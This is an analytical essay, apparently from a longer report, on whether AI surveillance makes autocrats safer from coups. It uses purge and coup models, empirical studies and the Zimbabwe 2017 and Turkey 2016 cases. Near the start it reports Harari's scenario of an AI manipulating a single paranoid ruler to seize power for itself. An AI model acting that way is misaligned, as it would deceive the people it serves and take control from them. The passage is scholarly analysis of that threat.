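The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that concentrating information in one place had handicapped twentieth-century dictatorships, but that AI could make it an advantage. Farrell, Newman and Wallace disagreed in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). As Farrell later summarised their case, officials manipulate any data that affects their careers, and machine learning cannot solve this because the problem is political. Biased results can also reinforce themselves, and autocracies have fewer open critics who might notice. For example, if a system flags a loyal general as a threat, agents will watch him more closely and find more small oddities, which will raise his risk score further. Farrell admits that the essay argued only that these effects were plausible and did not test them. Yang's experiment supports the part about censored data, but it did not involve officials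 or their careers.

In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari says that an AI which learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors and the press. To take over an authoritarian network, it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". He is talking about an AI that seizes power for itself, but the reasoning applies equally to a faction that uses one. He also notes that Roman emperors and Soviet premiers were always at risk of becoming their subordinates' puppets.

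Suppose each reader of a false report has a 30 per cent chance of believing it. A faction that has to deceive only the ruler succeeds 30 per cent of the time. If it has to deceive at least three members of a committee of five, and they judge independently, it succeeds about 16 per cent of the time. But if all five rely on the same briefing and tend to believe or doubt it together, the figure rises back towards 30 per cent. Harari's argument therefore depends on independent sources of information, and even a large politburo may have only one source. Harari's word "paranoid" also matters, because a paranoid ruler is hard to convince that an official is loyal and easy to convince that one is not. His paranoia protects him to some extent against hidden plotters, but it also makes it easier for a faction to turn him against loyal officials by framing them.

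### What rival analysts could catch

Manipulation of this kind works best when nobody else can check the assessment. A second agency with its own data might notice that a general was at a family funeral on the evening he supposedly met a plotter, and it would gain credit with the ruler for exposing the first agency's mistake. The protection this gives depends on how the ruler combines the two assessments. The table assumes that each agency has the same error rates as the system in the example of 3,000 officials, and that the agencies' honest errors are independent.

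| The ruler treats an official as a suspect if | Plotters flagged | Innocents flagged | Agencies a faction needs to hide a plotter | Agencies it needs to frame a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only agency flags him | about 5 | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Either of two agencies flags him | about 6 | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| Both agencies flag him | about 5 | fewer than 1 | 1 | 2 |

Using two agencies can make it harder for a faction to frame an official or to protect a plotter, but not both. If the ruler acts on a warning from either agency, a faction that controls one of them can frame whomever it likes. If he waits for warnings from both, the same faction can protect a plotter by keeping quiet. A sensible compromise would be to let either agency start an inquiry but dismiss no one until a third body has examined the evidence. The ruler could move the official away from troops in the meantime. He would have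 to trust the third body and deal with about 66 inquiries.

Rival analysts are probably better at detecting when a faction has framed someone than when it has hidden evidence. They can check the claims in an accusation, such as a meeting on a particular evening, but they would need some other reason to look for a missing record. This weakens the case that framing is a faction's best option, though only where someone is allowed to see the evidence before the arrest.

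The two agencies also need separate sources of data. If both use the same travel records, whoever maintains those records can mislead both, and their agreement will make the ruler more confident in a false result. The ruler also benefits if the agencies compete to expose each other's errors, but if he rewards whichever finds more traitors, both will report more, whether or not they exist.

Machines might replace some of the people who could lie to the ruler. Roberts tells Truex that a government could rely less on humans with their own incentives if machines produced the information. This is most convincing for data collection, since sensors have no such incentives, and less convincing for the later stages, where people still choose the labels, set the thresholds and prepare the briefing. Automation may therefore leave fewer people able to deceive the ruler while allowing each of them to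 affect many more assessments.

The ruler also has to be willing to hear that he is wrong. An analyst who clears a man the ruler already suspects takes a risk that few people will accept in a highly personalised regime. Outsiders can rarely see such disagreements, but they can look for officials who came under suspicion and later returned to senior posts, which suggests that somebody was able to defend them and that the ruler listened.

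## When fear of a purge leads to a coup

An official who has never considered betraying the ruler may join a coup if he expects the ruler to remove him anyway. AI could make this fear more common, because a ruler who can find and arrest a plotter within hours can just as quickly arrest a loyal official he no longer trusts.

### Why the ruler's promises don't reassure officials

Suppose a ruler promises his defence minister that he can keep his post as long as he stays loyal. Even if the minister believes that the ruler means it, in a year the ruler may want the post for a relative, believe a false report or decide that the minister has become too popular, and no court will make him keep his word. This is a commitment problem, in which both men might be better off if the promise were binding, but the ruler has no way to bind himself. The minister has a similar problem, since he can't prove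 that he will never plot.

Better tools for removing people make the problem worse. If a ruler needs several weeks and the politburo's consent to dismiss a general, the general can at least count on keeping his post for those weeks. But a ruler who can cancel the general's command codes tonight can't credibly promise him even one more day in command.

Punishment also deters disloyalty only if loyal officials mostly escape it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler removes 80 per cent of disloyal officials each year and 5 per cent of loyal ones. Staying loyal then cuts an official's risk of removal by 75 percentage points. If the ruler grows more suspicious and raises the share of loyal officials he removes to 60 per cent, loyalty cuts the risk by only 20 points.

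Past service to the ruler offers little protection from a purge. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews 2023) describes what happened to the three officers who led the 1968 coup in Iraq. Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr became president, Hardan al-Tikriti defence minister and Salih Ammash interior minister. Saddam Hussein, who sat with them on the ruling council, then convinced al-Bakr that al-Tikriti was plotting a coup. Al-Bakr removed al-Tikriti and later exiled him, and an assassin killed him in Kuwait. Ammash was removed next and sent to an embassy abroad. Nine years after al-Tikriti's removal, Saddam forced al-Bakr to resign.

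### How good a coup's chances have to be

An example with invented values shows how fear of a purge changes an official's decision. He values keeping his office at 1, dismissal at 0 and a failed coup at −1. A successful coup is also worth 1, since he keeps his office. Let *q* be the chance that the ruler purges him if he stays loyal, and *p* the chance that a coup would succeed. Loyalty is then worth 1 − *q*, and a coup is worth *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. A coup is therefore worth more to him than loyalty if *p* is above 1 − *q*/2.

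If the ruler kills or imprisons the people he purges, a purge may be as bad for them as a failed coup. Loyalty is then worth only 1 − 2*q*, and the threshold falls to 1 − *q*.

| Chance of a purge (*q*) | Chance of success a coup needs if a purge means dismissal | Chance of success a coup needs if a purge is as bad as a failed coup |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 20% |
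| 100% | 50% | 0% |

Harsh punishment has little effect on the risk of a coup while officials think a purge is unlikely, but it becomes very dangerous for the ruler once they expect one. An official who is certain of execution has nothing to lose by attempting even a hopeless coup. A ruler can reduce the danger by giving the people he removes a comfortable lesser post. If that post is worth 0.6, an official who sees an 80 per cent chance of being removed would need at least an 84 per cent chance of success to make a coup worthwhile.

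Only about half of recorded coup attempts succeed, so real plotters often accept worse odds than most of those in the table. Some may have misjudged their chances. Others presumably feared something worse than dismissal or hoped for more than their old job. If the official would become ruler after a successful coup, and he values that at 2, the threshold is (2 − *q*)/3 when a purge means dismissal. This gives 63 per cent if *q* is 10 per cent and 40 per cent if *q* is 80 per cent.

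A plot's chance of success also depends on whether it stays secret. In the earlier calculation, a plot by controllers had about a 32 per cent chance of staying secret and then succeeding, while an ordinary plot under AI monitoring had almost none. If both groups thought they had an 80 per cent chance of being purged, and that a purge would be as bad for them as a failed coup, the controllers would act and the ordinary officials would not. Monitoring may therefore let a ruler safely frighten most of the elite, but not the people who run the monitoring system or the automated forces.

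### When rulers purge

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that dictators purge when the risk of a coup is temporarily low, although many scholars had expected them to purge when it was high. A purge when the risk is high can provoke the coup that the ruler fears.

Her model has two periods. In the first, the ruler decides how severely to purge the officers who could overthrow him, and they see what he is doing. They can attempt a coup at once, with a chance of success *p*₁, or wait until the second period. Without a purge, their chance would then be *p*₂, but a purge of severity *c* cuts it to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). The officers therefore tolerate the purge as long as *c* is no more than *p*₂/*p*₁ − 1. For example, if their chance is 20 per cent now and would recover to 50 per cent later, they tolerate a *c* of up to 1.5. A purge of that severity cuts their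 later chance to 20 per cent, so a coup now would do no better than waiting.

If the officers are stronger now than they will ever be again, they attempt a coup even without a purge. This could matter a great deal while a regime is automating its forces. If generals have a 20 per cent chance of success today and expect machines to cut it to 5 per cent within three years, in the model they would rather act before the machines arrive, even if the ruler has no plans to remove anyone. He could try to buy them off, but Sudduth notes that bargaining tends to break down when a shift in power is large and rapid. The ruler would therefore probably be safer introducing automated forces slowly.

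To test the argument, she collected news reports on military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. She reasoned that a successful coup shows everyone that the new ruler has strong armed support, so few officers will dare to challenge him until that information is out of date. Leaders who had taken power in a coup faced a lower risk of another coup for about three years. They were also more likely than other leaders to purge officers for about the first six years. Leaders who had come to power in other ways purged least at the start, when they were most vulnerable. Across all leaders, rulers purged more, and removed more senior officers, when the estimated risk of a coup was below their country's usual level.

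These results fit the theory well, but they are weaker evidence about single-party regimes. Few general secretaries take office through a coup, and Sudduth left out North Korea, East Germany and Mongolia for lack of information. She also had to infer from news reports whether an officer lost his job for political reasons. *Purging militaries* (Sudduth 2020) introduces her later dataset of 1,007 purges in 116 countries between 1965 and 2005, which other researchers can use to check the pattern on more cases.

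Rulers sometimes misjudge when they can safely dismiss a commander. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. According to Sudduth, Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the new chief. Within 17 hours of the announcement, the army had taken the main state buildings and arrested Sharif. The dismissal took legal effect at once, but the new chief needed time to gain control of the troops. Automated units could switch to a new commander within seconds, which would remove this delay and leave officers much less chance to react.

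### Whom rulers purge

Goldring and Matthews studied 289 individual members of 32 ruling institutions, such as juntas and politburos, between 1948 and 2000. Each ruler had come to power in a coup that replaced the whole regime. These rulers purged 31 of the 289 members.

| Member of the ruling institution | Number | Share purged |
|---|---|---|
| Military or security, key plotter in the original coup | 82 | 17% |
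| Military or security, not a key plotter | 114 | 4% |
| Civilian, key plotter | 9 | 11% |
| Civilian, not a key plotter | 84 | 14% |

Goldring and Matthews explain that a new ruler needs men backed by soldiers or police to deal with protests and foreign threats, so he keeps most of them. The exceptions are those who helped him seize power, because they have shown they are willing to overthrow a ruler. Only one of the nine civilian plotters was purged, although Goldring and Matthews had expected them to be the most likely victims. Sparing a plotter can be a mistake. In Afghanistan, Hafizullah Amin helped bring President Taraki to power in 1978 and later had him killed.

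The sample is not random, because it consists of regimes chosen partly for the quality of the sources, and only five of the 32 institutions belonged to party regimes. The reasoning may still apply to the officials who build a ruler's automated forces. They too have shown that they can change who controls the state's weapons, and the ruler will need them less once the systems work. They may therefore expect a purge soon after they finish the work, and their best opportunity to prevent it is while they still have access.

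### Do purges make a ruler safer?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether purges make coups more likely. *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar, 2026) covers the cabinets of 402 autocratic leaders between 1967 and 2020, and finds that dismissals raise the likelihood of a coup attempt by about 4.5 percentage points. That appears to be the difference between dismissing nobody and dismissing the whole cabinet, so replacing one or two ministers would matter much less. *Double-Edged Swords* (Sudduth, 2026) reports that military purges in the previous three years make a successful attempt to remove the leader nearly 13 per cent less likely.

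Both findings can be true because one is about coup attempts and the other about successful coups. Purges may provoke more attempts while making each less likely to succeed. The findings also cover different groups, since cabinet ministers are not generals. And if rulers tend to purge the army when it is weak, as Sudduth argues, the low number of successful coups afterwards doesn't show that a purge would have been safe when the army was stronger.

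Baturo and Olar also found that rulers who move officials to other posts, instead of dismissing them, tend to stay in power longer. A ruler's predicted chance of losing office in a given year falls from 12 to 4 per cent as the share of the cabinet he moves rises from its lowest to its highest level. With a higher rate of dismissals, it rises from 6.5 to 23.5 per cent. These results are correlations, although they survived many checks. The link between dismissals and losing office disappeared after a failed coup, when a ruler may have little choice.

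Their explanation suggests a partial answer to the commitment problem. A ruler can't bind himself, but officials can see how he has treated their colleagues. Between 1965 and 1976, the Soviet leadership under Brezhnev replaced 62 regional party secretaries and gave 59 of them other posts. After watching this for ten years, an official had good reason to expect similar treatment. A new AI system could weaken that reassurance even if the ruler's intentions stayed the same, because officials would no longer know what leads him to suspect someone.

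In China, Xi Jinping has chosen to dismiss officers, nearly emptying the Central Military Commission. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's highest-ranking general. Sudduth notes that Xi himself had promoted many of the purged officers. She argues that a purge of this size without a backlash makes a leader even stronger, because the remaining officers conclude that nobody can resist him. Both her theory and the monitoring argument would predict the absence of a coup, so we can't infer from it how much surveillance contributed.

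### How much warning officials get

Fear of a purge endangers the ruler only if officials have time to act on it. If the security service arrests ten generals on the same night, and none of them suspected anything, *q* was low for each of them until it was too late. AI could help a ruler do this by drawing up the arrest list with fewer clerks and by cutting off all ten men's phones and command codes at the same time.

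Slow purges have given officials time to organise coups. Baturo and Olar describe how Angola's president dismissed his interior minister, Nito Alves, in 1976, but the ruling party left him in its top ranks for months. Alves organised other officials who expected the same fate and launched a coup six months after his dismissal. It failed only because Cuban troops intervened. In Niger in 2023, the president decided at a cabinet meeting to dismiss the head of his guard, who overthrew him two days later. The Soviet coup attempt of August 1991 came after the prime minister and the head of the KGB learned that they were about to be replaced.

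The KGB chief's case is the most worrying for a ruler who relies on surveillance. The head of a monitoring system is better placed than anyone to discover that the ruler plans to remove him, so the person who could do the most damage will also be the hardest to purge in secret.

An arrest kept secret from the public can still alarm the elite, because colleagues notice when a general misses three meetings in a row. If they think the ruler arrested him for something he did, they may feel no less safe. A wave of arrests is more alarming, particularly if the victims have something in common. Suppose the ruler arrests ten of 100 senior officials, and eight of the ten once served in the same province. Officials with no link to the province may put their own risk of arrest at 5 per cent, but the two or three who served there and are still free may put theirs at 80 per cent. They also know and trust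 each other. A system that finds suspects by tracing their connections would tend to produce arrests clustered in this way.

The effect of loyalty scores depends partly on who can see them. If nobody outside the security service knows the scores, most officials will see only a small risk to themselves. If officials can see their own scores, those with bad ones know they are in danger. If they can also see each other's, they know whom to approach about a coup. A ruler would therefore want to keep the scores secret, but the staff who run the system could warn their friends. A faction that wanted allies for a coup could also show a general a forged list with his name on it. The general would have no safe way to check, and a denial from the ruler would not reassure him.

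False alarms can turn loyal officials into plotters in the same way. In the earlier example of 3,000 officials, about 30 of the 35 whom the system flagged were innocent. If all 35 learn that the ruler usually removes flagged officials, the innocent ones have almost as much reason to want him gone as the real plotters. Some may start to meet in secret, which the system will log as evidence that the flags were correct. If monitoring is good enough, they will have little chance of organising a coup and may instead flee, sabotage their own departments or look for someone willing to kill the ruler.

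A fair investigation would reduce this danger. If investigators clear nine out of ten innocent suspects, and officials know it, being flagged raises an innocent official's *q* to only about 10 per cent. But the investigation takes time and alerts guilty officials that the ruler suspects them. The ruler can deny plotters that warning by acting quickly, but he then risks losing the loyalty of innocent officials.

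### Zimbabwe, November 2017

Zimbabwe was a dominant-party regime that held elections against other parties, so it is not a perfect match for a single-party state. On 6 November President Robert Mugabe, who was 93, dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, who had the support of key generals. On 13 November Constantino Chiwenga, the commander of the defence forces, met dozens of senior and middle-ranking officers and publicly criticised Mugabe. The army moved the next day. Soldiers occupied the state broadcaster and put Mugabe under house arrest. The ruling party, ZANU-PF, removed him as its leader on 19 November, and he resigned as president two days later, while parliament was impeaching him. Mnangagwa replaced him. In *Zimbabwe*, Beardsworth, Cheeseman and Tinhu (2019) say this was the purpose of the operation.

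Zimbabwe's 2017 military takeover meets the definition of a coup used here, and Tendi argues in *The Motivations and Dynamics of Zimbabwe's 2017 Military Coup* that it plainly was one, though the generals denied it. The party voted while soldiers were holding its leader, which shows that a coup and a party vote can overlap.

Accounts differ on why the generals acted. Some point to Mnangagwa's dismissal. Another says Chiwenga had little to lose because he faced dismissal, arrest and a treason charge after criticising Mugabe in public. Tendi, who interviewed participants and witnesses, replies that the coup was already under way when Chiwenga spoke. In his account, the final trigger was Mugabe's refusal that morning to meet his generals and discuss their disagreements.

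Tendi includes fear among the causes, since senior officers held insecure positions and worried about criminal prosecution. But he lists three others: anger that Mugabe was sidelining veterans of the independence war, Mugabe's weakening authority, and some generals' own political ambitions. The case therefore supports the idea that fear of removal contributes to coups, but not that fear alone was enough in this one. Some of the evidence comes from men who took part, and they had reason to stress their principles over their fears.

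Mugabe's refusal to talk fits the commitment problem. The generals might not have trusted a promise made at a meeting, but by refusing to meet he showed that he wasn't offering one. The threshold calculation helps explain why moderate fear could have been enough. Tendi reports that war veterans held the decisive army and air force commands and broadly supported the operation. In the illustration, if the generals put their chance of success at 90 per cent, a 20 per cent risk of dismissal would have justified a coup, as would a 10 per cent risk of something as bad as a failed coup.

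Better surveillance would probably not have saved Mugabe. A commander of the defence forces can openly call his officers to a security meeting, and Chiwenga made his criticism in public. Mugabe lacked forces that would obey him against his own generals. He would have needed automated guards or a loyal rival force.

### Turkey, July 2016

Turkey's failed coup is relevant because intercepted messages reportedly exposed many officers shortly before an expected purge. Turkey was not a single-party state either, since President Erdoğan's party had won contested elections.

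On 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish armed forces tried to seize power. The attempt had collapsed by the next day, and about 250 people died, not counting the plotters. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in the United States, who denied any involvement. Officials later said that before the coup attempt the intelligence service had obtained data from ByLock, a messaging app they linked to Gülen's movement. They said the data revealed tens of thousands of users, including several hundred officers. The military council that decides on promotions and retirements was due to meet in early August, and many people expected it to remove suspected Gülenists.

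If the officers knew they were on a list and that the council would soon meet, they had a strong reason to act and a deadline. But it is unclear how many of them knew about the ByLock data. It is also disputed whether Gülen ordered the coup and how much the government knew beforehand. A network large enough to attempt a coup had presumably existed for some time, so the expected purge may have determined when the officers acted more than whether they did.

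Prosecutors say that the plotters started several hours early, after an officer reported the plan to the intelligence service that afternoon. Once the plan was reported, the plotters had to choose between a rushed coup and probable arrest. Starting early meant that soldiers appeared on the streets while people were still awake and able to resist. A ruler may benefit from provoking a premature attempt if enough of his forces stay loyal to defeat it.

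The ByLock data also produced false alarms. In December 2017 prosecutors acknowledged that they had wrongly identified more than 11,000 people as users, because other apps had redirected their phones to ByLock's servers. By then the government had dismissed or arrested many people over the app. The error came too late to have caused the coup, but it shows that an innocent official can't count on the data to clear him, even on a question as simple as whether he used an app.

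## What statistical studies show about digital repression and coups

Nobody seems to have published a study yet that compares, across many regimes and years, how closely rulers watch their elites and how often members of those elites try to remove them. Researchers would need such a comparison to find out how many coups surveillance prevents, because histories of coups cover only the ones that took place. Existing studies relate digital repression to protest, regime survival or party unity, or they relate coups to something other than surveillance.

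### Protest and regime collapse

Frantz and colleagues studied dictatorships between 2001 and 2017. They built an index of digital repression from country experts' ratings of how far the government censors social media, how comprehensively it monitors political content there, how often it shuts down social media, shuts down the internet, and filters websites, and how widely people use state-controlled platforms. A second index measures digital capacity, meaning what a government could do if it chose to.

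The main test measured changes within each regime over time, so lasting differences between countries such as China and Chad should not affect the result. When a regime's score rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance that it faced any anti-government protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. The average chance was 58 per cent. The number of protests also fell, by roughly 6 to 10 per cent. One of the stricter checks added 20 other possible explanations one at a time, and the result stayed statistically significant with 18 of them.

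A rise in the digital repression index was associated with more torture and political killing by the state, so digital methods did not replace violence. Frantz and her co-authors conclude that digital tools help rulers choose targets for older methods. If rulers use the tools on officials in the same way, better monitoring would lead to more purges and increase the fear that can drive officials to attempt a coup.

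The evidence on regime survival is much weaker. In all, 41 regimes collapsed, an average of about 3.8 per cent a year. Across regimes, a digital repression score one unit higher was associated with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, but that estimate was at best borderline significant with one statistical method and clearly insignificant with others. Within the same regime over time, the effect was close to zero. So regimes that repress more online seem to last longer, but there is no sign that a regime becomes safer by increasing its digital repression.

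There may have been too few collapses to detect an effect. Only 35 had complete data, and Frantz and her co-authors note that the difference between regimes would probably be significant in a sample twice as large, provided the pattern held. Another explanation is that competent governments are good at both controlling the internet and staying in power. Regimes that survived had more digital capacity and more digital repression, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Having a ruling party that existed before the regime was associated with a yearly risk of collapse more than 3 percentage points lower, however the researchers made the comparison. The party may therefore matter more to a single-party regime's survival than its digital tools do.

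The paper does not test coups separately. Its measure of collapse combines coups with uprisings, lost elections and other endings, and it leaves out reshuffling coups. At 9 per cent, coups would account for only about four of the 41 collapses. Its example of surveillance of insiders is that Chinese censors often leave up posts about local corruption so that the leadership can see how local officials perform. That may help to catch a corrupt county chief, but it is unlikely to reveal a plot in the politburo.

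### What greater elite unity could mean

In *When Algorithms Replace Parties*, Martínez Pérez (2026) studies the elite directly, using data from 65 authoritarian regimes between 2000 and 2023. He argues that rulers used to depend on party bodies to tell them who was disloyal, and that AI surveillance lets them find out for themselves. Officials who know the ruler is watching hide their opinions and talk to each other less, so they can no longer bargain with the ruler as a group.

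To test this, he combined an index of AI surveillance adoption, developed by Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, with indicators of party organisation, elite cohesion and personalism from V-Party, a dataset on political parties. He controlled for lasting differences between regimes and for changes that affected all of them in the same year. Adoption was associated with greater elite cohesion, more personalisation and smaller ruling coalitions. It was also associated with stronger local party branches, so a party might lose influence over its leader while becoming better at controlling towns and villages.

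The published abstracts give the direction of these results but not their size, and coups are not among the outcomes. In a later abstract, presented in September 2026, Martínez Pérez adds that adoption reduced the elite's bargaining power. He expects the effect on cohesion to be weaker in older parties, which would matter for China and Vietnam, but neither abstract reports whether the data confirmed this. His argument mainly concerns regimes with weak institutions and divided elites, unlike most long-established single-party states.

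Cohesion is difficult to interpret because frightened officials also stop disagreeing in public. Suppose five members of a 20-member committee oppose the ruler. Whether he wins them over, frightens them into silence or replaces them with followers, outsiders will see the same united committee. If he wins the five over, he is safe from them, but if he only frightens them, they might join a coup as soon as they think it will succeed. Karpa's experiment on citizens in Kazakhstan makes this kind of silence plausible, and a theoretical model by Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik had predicted that informed people would censor themselves most, because they know that their views differ from the official line.

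If AI surveillance increases personalisation, it may also push the elite towards regime-change coups and assassination, and a measure of party cohesion would not detect that change.

Surveillance could also lower the risk of coups while making factional conflict worse. Digital tools are more powerful than older methods and more people can have them, so a minister might use them against a rival without planning to remove the ruler. Brookings' *How digital espionage tools exacerbate authoritarianism across Africa* warns that spyware could increase security officials' ability to monitor civilian officials. This is still a hypothesis, and the standard coup datasets can't be used to test it because they don't record which agencies had the tools or how often officials used them against each other.

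### Disinformation and rival elites

Rulers can also use the internet to discredit their rivals. In *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, Yoo and Moon (2025) examined 81 authoritarian countries from 2000 to 2014. They found that rulers were more likely to survive in office where the regime used more online disinformation. They argue that disinformation helps rulers justify purges, silences rival elites and deters them from mobilising support.

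The explanation fits how coups succeed, since a general whom the public already believes to be a foreign agent would struggle to convince other officers that he is about to win. But the study measures how long the ruler stays in power, which also depends on elections, uprisings and his health. Disinformation could therefore produce the same result by influencing only the public, with no effect on coups. The study also covers propaganda rather than surveillance, and its data end before most governments had AI tools that could monitor officials.

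### How the threat of unrest can protect a ruler

To explain why some autocrats publish economic statistics that could embarrass them, Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland argue in *Why do Autocrats Disclose?* (2018) that a ruler may be safer from his colleagues when the public is more able to revolt. People hesitate to protest unless they know that others share their opinion of the government, and public economic information helps them find out. A coup or an open split in the leadership then gives them an occasion to act, so officials who remove the ruler risk bringing down the regime and losing their own positions.

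In their model, a ruler first decides how much to disclose, and his colleagues then decide whether to replace him. In an example with invented numbers, he takes 60 per cent of the regime's income and his colleagues take 40 per cent. The benefits of continued cooperation raise the value of their share from 0.4 to 0.48. If they replace him, they get his 0.6 but lose those benefits. Since 0.6 is more than 0.48, they would replace him if there were no danger of revolt.

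Now suppose that a revolt has a one-in-six chance of bringing down the regime, which would leave everyone with nothing, and that replacing the ruler doubles this chance to one in three. Loyalty is then worth 5/6 × 0.48, and a coup is worth 2/3 × 0.6, both of which equal 0.40. In the model, colleagues stay loyal when the two are equal. The ruler therefore discloses just enough to create this risk, because a revolt would remove him too.

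In general, the risk of revolt the ruler needs to deter a coup is (*λ* − *a*)/(*ωλ* − *a*), where *λ* is his share, *a* is what his colleagues get under him, and *ω* is the factor by which a coup multiplies the chance of revolt. If a coup would triple that chance instead of doubling it, a risk of about 9 per cent is enough. Hollyer and his co-authors expect *ω* to be higher for long-serving and personalist rulers, who have less to fear from their colleagues and so less reason to disclose.

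One study measured governments' openness by checking which of 240 economic statistics were available for each country in the World Bank's data between 1980 and 2010, then compared openness with how rulers lost office. In most versions of the test, the risk of a ruler being removed by a coup was 35 to 40 per cent lower when a government was one standard deviation more open. For one type of regime, a new ruler's chance of being removed by a coup in his first year was about 3.25 per cent at low openness and 1.75 per cent at high openness.

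These estimates are imprecise because coups removed only 36 or 37 of the roughly 90 rulers in the tests. The true reduction could plausibly be from 3 to 58 per cent under one classification of regimes, and from about zero to 49 per cent under another. Hollyer and his co-authors say they can't draw causal conclusions from such data. For example, more capable governments may both collect better statistics and have fewer coups. The researchers tried to account for this by adjusting for income per head and earlier coups.

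Unlike the other studies, this one measures coups, but only successful ones. That count probably works least well for single-party regimes. Hollyer and his co-authors acknowledge that counting coups misses other infighting, particularly in more institutionalised regimes. They were also surprised to find fewer coups in party-based regimes, where they suspect infighting is better hidden, than in military ones. The difference disappeared as a ruler approached 15 years in office.

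### Could suppressing protest loosen elite discipline?

If the danger of revolt keeps a ruler's colleagues loyal, using digital repression to stop protests may also remove a reason for them to tolerate him. In the example above, suppose digital repression halves the chance of a successful revolt, from one in six to one in twelve under the existing ruler, and from one in three to one in six after a coup. Loyalty is then worth 0.44 to his colleagues and a coup 0.50. Digital repression raises the value of both options, but it raises the value of a coup more because the risk of revolt was higher after a coup.

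The effect could be small in practice. Frantz and her co-authors found that a large rise in digital repression lowered the yearly chance of protest by only about a tenth of its average. If the chance of a successful revolt also fell by a tenth, a coup that was certain to succeed would be worth 0.42 to the colleagues, and loyalty 0.41. If a failed coup left them with nothing, a 3 per cent chance of failure would be enough to keep them loyal. If the chance of revolt were halved instead, it would take a 12 per cent chance of failure.

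The risk of a coup depends on whether the ruler's tools also monitor the elite. A system that filters the internet and tracks protesters but leaves generals alone could make a coup more attractive. Monitoring the generals as well would probably more than offset this effect. Success against protesters is therefore not evidence that a ruler is safe from his colleagues.

Less protest may also mean fewer coups. Large protests can show officers that the ruler is weak, and Hollyer and his co-authors cite research by Casper and Tyson finding that protests and coups each made the other more likely. Inkstick's *Archetypes of Autocracy Part II* describes a study of Africa and Latin America between 1990 and 2006 by Davenport, Rezaee Daryakenari and Wood. They argue that rulers are vulnerable to coups when repression looks weaker than a challenge would normally call for, and to revolution when it is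 far harsher. If digital repression keeps protests small, the ruler has fewer occasions to look weak.

Both effects could exist. Preventing protests removes occasions for officers to see that a ruler is in trouble, but it also makes a coup less dangerous for the plotters. None of these studies measures which effect is larger, and the answer may depend on what happens during the coup itself. Plotters who control the internet shutdown system can keep the public from organising against them, which lowers the risk of public resistance that Hollyer and his co-authors rely on. But if the ruler's side controls the system, he can leave the network running and call people into the streets.

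### When fear of a coup comes before surveillance

A ruler who expects a coup has more reason to buy surveillance, so researchers may find more surveillance in regimes that were already in danger. This reverse causation can hide a real benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that surveillance halves the yearly risk of a coup. Without it, 50 high-threat regimes each face an 8 per cent risk, and 50 low-threat regimes each face a 2 per cent risk.

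| | High-threat regimes | Low-threat regimes | Average yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| With surveillance | 40, at 4% each | 10, at 1% each | 3.4% |
| Without surveillance | 10, at 8% each | 40, at 2% each | 3.2% |

Someone who compared only the averages would conclude that surveillance does nothing or makes coups slightly more likely. The bias can also make surveillance look more protective than it is. A ruler who has already defeated his rivals can more easily spend money on cameras, and his later security would then seem to result from them. Similarly, personalisation might lead to AI surveillance instead of following from it.

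Using the previous year's level of repression, as Frantz and her co-authors did, helps put events in the right order, but a ruler can foresee a threat more than a year ahead. Comparing a regime with itself over time removes the influence of anything constant, such as the party's founding date, but not the influence of a power struggle that begins in the year the ruler orders the system.

CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism* reports that coup-prone countries were not more likely than others to receive technology from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, but countries that had received Chinese aid were. This makes one form of reverse causation, in which the risk of a coup leads governments to acquire the technology, less likely for Huawei's customers. But many of the contracts are secret, and a country's history of coups may be a poor measure of how worried its ruler is in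 a given year. A ruler might also buy general telecommunications equipment from Huawei for many reasons and use a different supplier to watch his ministers.

Several recent studies examine what leads governments to use digital repression. Carter and Carter (2025), in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, ask whether Huawei's transfers help governments expand surveillance, shut down or filter the internet, and punish people for what they post. Daminov (2024), in *When Do Authoritarian Regimes Use Digital Technologies for Covert Repression?*, looks for combinations of conditions that lead to heavy covert repression in 83 non-democratic regimes, and finds that some technologically backward autocracies use it much more than some advanced ones. These studies examine repression rather than coups, but they are useful for a future test of coups because anything that makes a ruler adopt these tools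 might also affect his chances of being overthrown.

The most convincing design so far compares places within one single-party state. Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* studies the gradual introduction of the Golden Shield, a digital surveillance system for China's police. Counties completed the system at different times, so Xu could use a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes in counties that had the system with changes over the same period in counties that did not yet have it. A new national leader or a nationwide campaign would affect both groups, so it would not by itself explain a difference between them.

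Xu found that surveillance led local governments to spend more on public security, arrest more activists, and provide fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government has to keep everyone reasonably content when it can't identify its most determined opponents. Once it can identify them, it can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. The same logic would apply to officials if a ruler who could identify the disloyal ones cut benefits for the rest. But Xu studied citizens, and a county has no politburo that could remove the national leader. The police ministry may also have chosen counties where it expected trouble, though the results held in several checks for this.

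### What the indexes measure

The studies differ in what they count as control and in what they count as its result.

| Study | Cases | Form of control or openness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frantz and colleagues | Dictatorships, 2001–2017 | Experts' ratings of internet and social media repression | Protest, state violence and regime collapse |
| Martínez Pérez | 65 regimes, 2000–2023 | Adoption of AI surveillance | Elite cohesion, coalition size and personalisation |
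| Yoo and Moon | 81 countries, 2000–2014 | Online disinformation | Ruler's survival in office |
| Hollyer and colleagues | About 90 rulers, 1980–2010 | Availability of economic statistics | Removal of the ruler by a coup |
| Xu | Chinese counties | Police surveillance system | Security spending, arrests and public goods |

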